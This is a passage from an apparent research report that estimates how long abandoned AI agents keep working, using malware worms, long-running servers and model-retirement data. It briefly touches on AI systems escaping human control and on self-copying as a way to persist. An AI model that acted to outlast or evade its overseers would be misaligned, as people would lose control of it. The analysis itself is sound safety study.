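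People created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. A seventh agent changed code and settings under human supervision. One of the agents' background programs could write a missing script, but it had to send a person a request for anything it couldn't build. The researchers also kept adding parts to the system, so the run doesn't show how long an unchanged version would have lasted.

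An early fault shows why this help mattered. A timer woke one agent every five minutes, day and night, at a few cents each time. Most of the agent's daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep. The agent's logs recorded the problem, but the researchers, not the agent, lengthened the interval. They later let the agents change this setting.

Money was a bigger problem. The agents had a starting balance of $600, which ran out before any of them earned enough to keep going. From 9 May, the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. An agent first earned income by itself on day 85, when a stranger bought its book of essays for $5, equal to eight hours of the allowance. The example agents are much cheaper to run and don't have to earn anything while their operators' automatic payments continue.

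Masumori and colleagues observed that a model can be good at solving a problem it is assigned but much worse at finding the problems it has to solve to keep itself going. This suggests that scores on repair tests overstate how well an abandoned agent would maintain itself. OpenLife also ran for only twelve weeks, which is too short to test most kinds of decay. Even the shortest-lived models in the table of 16 retirements were available for more than four times as long.

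### Longer tasks and longer lives

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, described long-term autonomous operation as "not yet feasible" (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). It found that agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. The report was discussing whether AI systems could escape human control, which would require much more complicated plans than copying a river level. It also noted that the length of task agents can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

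Agents have improved since then. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), updated in May, estimates that Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks of at least 16 hours. METR considers its measurements beyond that length unreliable.

OpenLife doesn't contradict the February assessment, because people kept its agents running. METR's result suggests that the length of a repair is no longer the main obstacle, since many repairs take a skilled person much less than 16 hours. But a model that succeeds only half the time needs someone to step in when it fails, and an abandoned agent has nobody to do that.

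Even unreliable repairs could extend an agent's life considerably. An agent with no fixed end date would double its average life by fixing half of the faults that would otherwise stop it. This assumes that it notices every fault and that a failed repair does no further damage.

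## Computers and programs that ran for years unattended

AI agents are too new for anyone to know how long an abandoned one could last. But some older computers have run for decades with little attention, and some self-spreading programs stayed active for years after their makers abandoned them.

### A heating controller and a file server

A Commodore Amiga computer controlled the heating and air conditioning of 19 public schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan. It switched boilers, fans and pumps on and off, and exchanged signals with the buildings by radio, according to WOOD TV's *1980s computer controls GRPS heat and AC* (2015). A local high-school student wrote the program. WOOD TV dates the installation to the early 1980s, but this must be wrong. Engadget's *An '80s-era Amiga controls the heating for an entire school district* (2015) identifies the machine as an Amiga 2000, which came out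 in 1987, according to Dellinger's *A 1980s Commodore PC has controlled this school district’s A/C*. The computer was therefore at most about 28 years old when it became famous in June 2015.

The Amiga needed almost nothing from outside the school district except electricity, but people did look after it. By 2015 it was on its second mouse and third monitor. Whenever it had a problem, the district called the original programmer, who still lived nearby. The radio link shared a frequency with the maintenance staff's walkie-talkies, and when the two interfered, everyone had to stay off the radio for up to 15 minutes.

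Lasser (2016), in *Grand Rapids Amiga*, asked the district for all its records about the machine. The district had only one, a February 2013 invoice for replacing the hard disk. There were no maintenance logs, so earlier repairs may have gone unrecorded. In spring 2016 the Amiga still controlled all but one of the district's buildings. The district had put it on a list of things to replace, but a new system would cost $1.5 million to $2 million.

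A server at a large financial company came closer to running untouched. It used Novell's NetWare 3.12 operating system to share files and printers among up to 100 people on an office network. It started on 23 September 1996 and ran for 6,030 days without a restart, until late March 2013. TekRevue's *NetWare File Server Runs Continuously For More Than 16 Years* reports that a central battery system protected it from power cuts and that its disks had started to fail, while Slashdot's *NetWare 3.12 Server Taken Down After 16 Years of Continuous Duty* quotes an article saying that staff switched it off because the disks had become too noisy. The evidence for the 6,030 days is a picture of the server's screen that an online forum member posted, according to DevX's *If Only the Cloud Had Netware’s Uptime*.

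A third machine, made by Stratus, was still in use after 24 years, according to Slashdot's *Server Runs Continuously For 24 Years* (2017). Stratus specialises in computers with duplicate parts, so one can fail without stopping the machine. An employee believed that nobody had updated the machine's operating system for 15 years, and he couldn't remember an unplanned shutdown. One reader objected that 24 years of use doesn't mean 24 years without a restart. The difference hardly matters for an agent that starts again by itself.

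### The server behind the wall

The best-known story about a forgotten computer is probably untrue. Maintenance workers at the University of North Carolina supposedly sealed a server behind a wall by mistake, and it ran there for four years before anyone found it. The story spread from a four-sentence item in the magazine *InformationWeek* with no named department or witness. Farrar (2001) forwarded the item to a mailing list in *Tyler's Missing Server* on 10 April 2001. Two days later, The Register's *Missing Novell server discovered after four years* (2001) retold the story for a larger audience.

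About a month after the story appeared, a director of academic computing at the university called it an urban legend. An online discussion started by Citizen (2016) quotes his statement, which Sun Microsystems had published. Sun competed with Novell, whose software was supposedly running on the server. The director also spoke only for his own organisation, so his denial doesn't rule out a server in another department.

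Members of a local Linux users' group looked for better evidence in *In search of the walled machine at UNC* (2002). Vestal forwarded a message from a security analyst at the university, who called the story a complete myth. Thunder Bear found that Novell had repeated the story on its website but that the university's site didn't mention it. Carnes remembered a newspaper report that placed the server in the medical school and quoted an administrator there. Another member and a librarian searched that newspaper and several newspaper indexes but found nothing.

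The details also vary between tellings. In a version mentioned in *History* (2005), a thread on a Debian mailing list, the server ran for seven or eight years. A commenter in the discussion that Citizen started had heard a version by about 1990 that involved an IBM computer, probably in a bank. One of these versions may be based on a real event, but the story is too poorly supported to be evidence of how long a machine can run unattended.

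### Voyager's engineers

NASA launched its two Voyager probes in 1977 and was still in contact with both in 2025. Nobody can replace their parts, but engineers look after them constantly by radio. In November 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data. The engineers traced the fault to a memory chip and moved the affected code to other parts of the memory, and the probe was sending readable data again in April 2024. Without the engineers, it would have kept sending unreadable data until its power ran out.

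The Voyager probes can recover from a few faults without help from Earth. In July 2023, a mistaken command pointed Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth. Engineers restored contact two weeks later with an unusually strong signal. Without it, the probe would have corrected its aim in October, because its program resets its orientation several times a year. An operator could give an agent's scaffold a similar rule, such as restarting the machine after three days without a successful reading.

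### Worms that outlived their makers' interest

Conficker is a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It infects Windows computers and first appeared in November 2008. By early 2009, security companies and internet organisations had taken over most of the addresses where it looked for instructions, and its makers later abandoned it.

The Conficker worm still infected well over 6 million systems in 2010, according to Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker*. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) put the number at nearly a million about six years after the worm appeared. After 12 years, the security company Bitdefender was still registering up to 150,000 detections a month, according to *After 12 Years, Malware’s puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die*. The detection figure isn't comparable with the other two, because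 one infected computer can cause many detections.

Asghari and colleagues used logs of infected computers trying to reach Conficker's old addresses from February 2009 to September 2014. They counted the different internet addresses seen in each hour, because over longer periods one computer could appear under many addresses. A German household typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months. The hourly count gives too low a total but a fair picture of the trend.

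In the median country, infections fell by 37% a year after a peak that typically came around the end of 2010. At that rate, six million infections at the end of 2010 would have fallen to about 1.1 million by September 2014, which roughly fits the separate counts. Across countries, the annual decline ranged from about 23% to over 50%. National campaigns to help people clean their computers had no visible effect on the rate of decline.

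The second worm, a version of the PlugX family of spying programs, dates from July 2020 and spreads on USB flash drives. All its copies looked for instructions at a single internet address, which the worm's operators gave up. SecurityWeek reports that the worm had probably infected too many computers for them to manage. In September 2023, two researchers at the security company Sekoia took over the address for $7, according to their slides (Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*).

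They had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record. Instead, more than three years after the worm was created, 90,000 to 100,000 addresses contacted their address every day, and about 2.5 million contacted it at least once within six months. SecurityWeek treats the 2.5 million as a count of infected computers, but many computers were probably counted more than once under different addresses.

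Counting addresses can give a much higher figure than counting computers. Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) reports that at least 45,000 IP addresses in the United States had communicated with the worm's server since September 2023. The FBI had deleted the worm from about 4,258 US computers and networks by January 2025, according to the Justice Department (2025). Changing addresses may not explain the whole gap, because some computers may have been switched off or cleaned before the FBI reached them.

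Both worms were largely useless to their makers long before they disappeared. They kept copying themselves and checking for instructions, but the makers no longer sent any. In this report's terms, they were still running after their working life had ended.

### How copying replaces repair

A worm doesn't have to repair a copy that stops working, as long as it makes new ones fast enough. Suppose that each copy is lost at a rate d per year and produces lasting new copies at a rate b. The expected number of copies after t years is then:

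N(t) = N(0) × exp((b − d) × t)

The number of copies grows while they are made faster than they are lost. Conficker stopped growing when it had infected most of the computers it could reach. It then lost copies faster than it made them, but it had so many that the decline took years. At 37% a year, a million copies would take about 30 years to fall to one. If there were only one copy to begin with, the same rate of decline would leave only a 6% chance of lasting six years.

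New copies can also replace ones that people have removed. Conficker repeatedly reinfected some companies' computers. PlugX can remain on a flash drive after the computer it infected has been cleaned, and the drive needs no power or network connection to preserve it. If somebody plugs the drive into another computer and opens the worm's file, the infection starts again.

But one change can affect every copy, as with agents that share a model snapshot. Microsoft's security update closed the Windows flaw that Conficker first used to spread, so no copy could use it to infect an updated computer. A later version could still infect some updated computers through USB devices and shared folders with weak passwords. The worms also relied on the owners of infected computers, who paid for electricity, replaced broken parts and switched the machines on each morning, usually without knowing that a worm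 was there. Neither example agent copies itself, so each one's survival depends on a single machine.

### What the survivors have in common

| Case | Task | What it needed from outside | Human care | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Rapids Amiga | Switching heating and cooling | Power and a local radio link | New parts, and repairs by its programmer | Still in use in spring 2016 |
| NetWare server | Sharing files and printers | Power and an office network | Backup power and people on site | Staff switched it off after 16 years because of its disks |
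| Voyager 1 | Measuring space and sending data | Antennas on Earth | Constant supervision | Still in contact in 2025 |
| Conficker | Copying itself | Unprotected Windows computers | None for the worm, but owners maintained the computers | Slow decline |
| PlugX worm | Copying itself | Windows computers and flash drives | The same | Clean-up began in 2024 |

The two office machines had stable tasks and barely needed the internet. A boiler still accepts the same signal after 20 years, and the financial company could keep its office network compatible with the old server. Nobody had to install a new operating system on either machine. The worms also did best where computers stayed out of date. Asghari and colleagues link Conficker infections to unlicensed copies of Windows, whose users often turn off automatic updates.

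None of the three machines with known tasks was abandoned in the sense used here, because somebody would have noticed a fault within hours. If the Amiga had stopped, staff would have had to switch the heating in each building by hand, and if the NetWare server had stopped, up to 100 people would have lost their files.

### Why famous survivors give no failure rate

News reports about very old computers have survivorship bias because journalists have no reason to write about the ones that failed early, such as a file server that broke in 1999. One server started in 1996 ran for 16 years, but nobody knows how many similar servers started that year, so we can't tell what share of them lasted that long.

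The earlier estimates for a home computer show how little one survivor proves. The central estimate was a combined hardware failure rate of 11.8% a year, with a range from 3.7% to 36.3%. Suppose that a million machines started in 1996 and that the rate stayed constant:

| Failure rate per year | Machines still running after 16.5 years |
|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 543,000 |
| 11.8% | About 143,000 |
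| 36.3% | About 2,500 |

Even at the highest rate, there would be many survivors for a journalist to find. The NetWare server is therefore consistent with all three estimates and shows only that such a long run is possible.

Conficker is different because the logs included most infected computers, not just the longest-lasting ones. The rate they give measures how fast people cleaned or replaced their computers, minus any new infections, so it doesn't show how fast unattended computers break.

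### Which features the example agents could share

Like the long-lived machines, both agents have a fixed task. Only Agent A, which runs in a data centre, has power as stable as the NetWare server's.

Agent B can keep the same model and inference program for as long as its hardware lasts, much as the NetWare server kept its operating system. Agent A can't, because its provider decides when to retire the model. But Agent B's browser still has to keep up with changes to websites that its operator doesn't control. In contrast, the school district owned both the Amiga and the boilers, so neither changed without the district's knowledge.

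An operator could make Agent B more like the Amiga by connecting a river sensor directly to the computer and having the agent save each reading to a local file. The agent would then no longer need a browser, passwords or an internet connection. It wouldn't need a language model either, because a few lines of ordinary code could copy the number. The model is useful mainly for dealing with websites that other people design and change, and those websites are also a large part of what limits the agent's life.

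## Estimated lifespans of hosted and self-hosted agents

Half of agents like Agent A, with a pinned model snapshot, would probably stop completing their task within about five months of losing their operator. For agents like Agent B, the figure is about 13 months if they depend on websites and nearly six years if they use nothing outside their own computer. These estimates are rough because they combine measured rates with several guesses.

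An agent counts as running if its scaffold still starts every morning, and as working only if both angling clubs receive the correct river level. The estimates assume that the bills are paid from a bank account with enough money, nobody unplugs the machine, the browser updates itself, and the agent doesn't repair its own software. If the server were instead billed to a payment card that expires in two years, Agent A would last two years at most.

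### The rates behind the estimates

| Lasting failure | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three web pages disappears | 6% | 14.4% | 45% | Pew's survey; low value assumed |
| A redesigned form defeats the model | 4% | 14.7% | 44% | Measured loss per version; frequency assumed |
| A website blocks the agent or adds a login check | 6% | 15% | 45% | Assumed |
| The river figure changes meaning without an error | 1% | 3% | 10% | Assumed |
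| The browser and its driver stop working | 1% | 3% | 10% | Assumed |
| The scaffold no longer starts | 1% | 2% | 5% | Assumed |
| Agent A loses its server or hosting account | 2% | 5% | 10% | Assumed |
| Agent A's API key, account or request format fails | 1% | 3% | 10% | Assumed |
| Agent B's hardware fails or doesn't restart | 3.7% | 11.8% | 36.3% | Earlier hardware estimate |
| **Agent A, total per year** | 22% | 60.1% | 179% | Excludes model retirement |
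| **Agent B, total per year** | 22.7% | 63.9% | 195.3% | |

(A total above 100% means that an agent would meet more than one such failure a year on average.)

For missing pages, the central value is three times Pew's ten-year average of 4.8% a year. The high value uses 15% a year, the rate at which the newest pages in Pew's sample disappeared.

The redesign experiments measure losses per version, so calculating a yearly rate requires assuming how often websites change. In *SkillShift-Bench*, the average success rate fell from 46% to 36% on a different version of a website, a relative loss of 22%. If each club redesigns its form every three years, the rate is 2 × 1/3 × 22%, or 14.7% a year. The low value assumes a redesign every five years that stops one agent in ten from working, and the high value assumes a redesign every year with the same 22% loss.

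The low and high totals assume that every rate is low or high at the same time, so the true total probably lies well inside that range.

### Agent A with a pinned snapshot

Suppose that the provider offers each model for 14 months and the operator leaves at a random point in that period. The share of agents whose model is still available after t months is then 1 − t/14. Multiplying this by the survival formula gives the share still working, with t in years in the first factor:

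S(t) = exp(−0.60 × t) × (1 − t/14 months)

After six months, 57% of agents still have their model and 74% have avoided every other failure, so 42% still work. After a year, 14% still have their model and 55% have avoided every other failure, so 8% still work. Half of the agents have stopped by five months. With the low failure rates and a 21-month model lifetime, half have stopped by about nine months. With the high rates and a 12-month lifetime, half have stopped by about three months.

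Without the correction for operators who leave midway through a model's life, every agent would have the full 14 months, and half would still work after nearly 14. An operator can gain the same nine months with little work by moving the agent to a newly released snapshot on the last day before abandoning it, as long as the new model works with the scaffold.

An agent's lifespan also depends on the type of model it uses. OpenAI's coding and chat variants have had much shorter lives than its main models. GPT-5-Codex lasted ten months and GPT-5.3 Chat five, according to the dates on endoflife.date. If a model lasted seven months, half of the agents using it would stop within three months. Microsoft normally sets the retirement date of a model on its Azure cloud at 18 months after launch and grants no extensions. An 18-month model life would raise the estimate only from five months to six, because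 operators would still, on average, abandon their agents midway through the model's life.

After its model is retired, Agent A would keep running until its server is lost or its scaffold no longer starts. These failures have a combined rate of 7% a year, which gives a median running time of ln(2) / 0.07, or about ten years. This is probably an overestimate, since failure rates tend to rise with age. Even so, a typical Agent A would spend far longer sending requests to a retired model than it spent copying river levels.

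### Agent A with replacement models

With an alias or automatic upgrade, an agent no longer fails for certain when its model is retired, but each change of model might break it. No study gives that risk for agents like these. If one change in five breaks the agent and a change comes every 14 months, the failure rate rises by 20% / 1.17 years, or 17.1% a year. The total rate is then 77.2% a year, and half of the agents stop within ln(2) / 0.772 years, or about 11 months.

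The risk of a bad change could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. With the other rates unchanged, the estimated lifespan is 13 months at 5% and eight months at 50%.

This applies only if the upgrade happens. Some aliases stop working when their models are retired, and Azure doesn't automatically upgrade deployments with reserved capacity.

A second provider helps only modestly if its model is also pinned and partway through its life. The later of two random retirement dates falls after 9.3 months on average, compared with seven months for a single date. Half of the agents would then stop within about seven months. A newly released fallback raises this to nearly 14 months, if the switch works.

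### Agent B with and without the web

At a failure rate of 63.9% a year, half of the Agent Bs on the river task stop within 13 months. They last only slightly longer than Agent As with automatic upgrades, because the websites account for about three-quarters of Agent B's total failure rate.

The definition of success affects estimated lifespan more than most of the rates do. If a correct entry at one club counts as success, half of the agents still work after 24 months.

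Suppose Agent B instead transcribes a large archive of scanned logbooks from its own disk, a few pages a day. It no longer needs a browser or a router. Taking the router's 2% out of the hardware rate and adding 2% for the scaffold gives 11.8% a year again, so half of these agents last 5.9 years. Nearly all the failures that end this task also stop the scaffold, so working life and running time are almost the same.

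That figure assumes that the computer restarts automatically after a power cut. Otherwise, with two power cuts a year, half of these machines would stop within about four months.

The estimate also assumes that the scaffold limits the length of the agent's notes. In *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026), a test of five simulated characters run by a small local model, two of three runs reached their target of 52 simulated weeks. The third stopped after 50 because its prompt had reached the maximum length. An agent that adds everything to its prompt therefore has another fixed end date that nobody has recorded, like the date its disk fills.

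Many real agents are less robust than the two examples, which start afresh each morning and keep their notes on disk. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examined agents that developers had packaged in containers. An ordinary restart erased information in 37% of the agents that needed to keep it permanently, and 88.5% of the agents with background work had no way to resume an interrupted run.

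### The four arrangements compared

The first two columns of figures show when half of the agents have stopped, with the low and high cases in brackets.

| Arrangement | Running time | Working life | Working after 1 year | Working after 2 years | Most influential input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, pinned snapshot | 10 years (5–23) | 5 months (3–9) | 8% | 0% | Time left before the model retires |
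| Agent A, automatic upgrade | 10 years (5–23) | 11 months (4–33) | 46% | 21% | Chance that a new model breaks the agent |
| Agent B, web task | 6 years (2–19) | 13 months (4–37) | 53% | 28% | Redesigns |
| Agent B, local task | 6 years (2–19) | 6 years (2–19) | 89% | 79% | Restarting after a power loss |

An agent that uses the pinned snapshot has an estimated lifespan of 14 months if it is abandoned on the model's release day, but only one month if it is abandoned a month before the model's retirement. For Agent B's web task, raising the redesign rate from low to high shortens the estimate from 16 months to nine, but missing pages and blocked access matter nearly as much. For the local task, the restart risk alone shortens the estimate from eight years to three.

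Self-repair would help some arrangements much more than others. If the agents fixed half of their website and browser faults, Agent B's estimated lifespan would rise from 13 months to 21, while the pinned Agent A would gain less than a month.

### Where the evidence conflicts

The estimates assume that an installed scaffold has a 2% chance each year of becoming unable to start. They don't use studies that rerun old code or examples of long-lived machines, because neither gives a failure rate for an installed agent. The studies suggest quick decay, but most of the failures occur during installation. The Amiga and the NetWare server ran for decades, but they are famous because they lasted so long.

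An agent that a platform constantly rebuilds from its recipe would also face the measured failure rate of 15% a year. This would shorten its estimated lifespan from 5.9 years to 2.6 on the local task, but only from 13 months to between 10 and 11 on the web task.

Published retirement dates are exact, but repairs can be spread over months. Kim found that in the week after each of three Claude retirements, developers made 25 times as many repairs as in an average week of the two months before. After Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, they made only 1.3 times as many. Google had postponed that shutdown from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and developers replaced the model at a nearly constant pace from February to July. Kim couldn't tell whether Google had withdrawn the model gradually or few of the projects still relied on it.

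These dates show when people made repairs, which may be long after the failure, so they aren't a good reason to replace the formula's sudden end with a gradual one. The sudden end can come at very different times on different services. Microsoft retired the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o from standard Azure deployments on 31 March 2026, more than nine months before its shutdown date at OpenAI.

The estimates differ most on how often website redesigns stop an agent. Of the fixed scripts written for real websites, 81.7% failed within six months, a rate of about 340% a year. The central estimate for a model that reads the page is 14.7% a year. If the model adapted no better than a script and the clubs changed their forms as often as those websites changed, half of the Agent Bs would stop within about two months. Nobody seems to have followed a model-driven agent through a year of real redesigns,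 and doing so would improve the web estimates more than any other measurement.

### How long researchers have seen agents and bots last

There seems to be no published estimate, in months or years, of how long an unattended agent keeps completing its task. The closest work, *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026), uses "agent lifespan" to mean changes in accuracy over 50 to 200 simulated sessions. It tested whether agents could still recall and update facts as their memories filled up. Accuracy generally fell, and agents sometimes gave fluent answers after losing the value they needed.

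At one session a day, 200 sessions would take less than seven months, and the websites and software around the agent didn't change during the test. The river task also needs little memory. The result matters more for an agent that relies on its notes and gets automatic upgrades. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained an agent's memory, the agent lost facts it had kept before, although memory systems that mainly stored and searched past records were almost unaffected.

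Tests in real time are much shorter. *Nexus* (2026) tested an agent once on a router and once on a cloud server, and both times it still worked after two hours without commands.

The largest observations of deployed agents come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found a median of 2.48 minutes between an account's first and last action, and only 13.1% of 15,082 accounts were active for at least 72 hours. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covered 40 days and found that 92.7% of the 53,809 agents with at least five actions were silent for the last two days.

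Decay can explain very little of this. At Agent B's central rate, only about 7% of agents would fail within 40 days. Most of the Moltbook agents probably stopped posting because their operators switched them off or sent them elsewhere. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) also suggests that many were abandoned experiments, since 474 of the 629 agents it classed as autonomous posted nothing in a later period. It found that agents on a timer resumed on their own after the platform restarted, before people returned to theirs. The Moltbook figures are therefore better evidence of how soon people lose interest in an agent than of how long it could last without them.

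Older studies of bots have similar problems. *Dissecting a Social Botnet* (2016) followed automated Twitter accounts for 35 weeks. The median lifespan was two weeks for 43 early, short-lived accounts and 28 weeks for accounts in the later stage, but operators controlled all the accounts. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) measured infected household devices and cites an earlier median lifespan of five hours. Those bots take a new identity after each restart, so one that ran for years could appear in the data as hundreds of short-lived bots.

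Part of an agent system can stop working while the rest keeps running. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) describes a laboratory instrument in which an agent helped monitor fruit flies through a camera. In a 26-day run, the agent was logged out for 11 days, but the camera kept taking pictures because a separate program controlled it. In an earlier version, the pictures depended on a live-stream service that somebody stopped during other work. Nothing restarted the recording, and the researchers lost 51 hours of pictures before anyone noticed.
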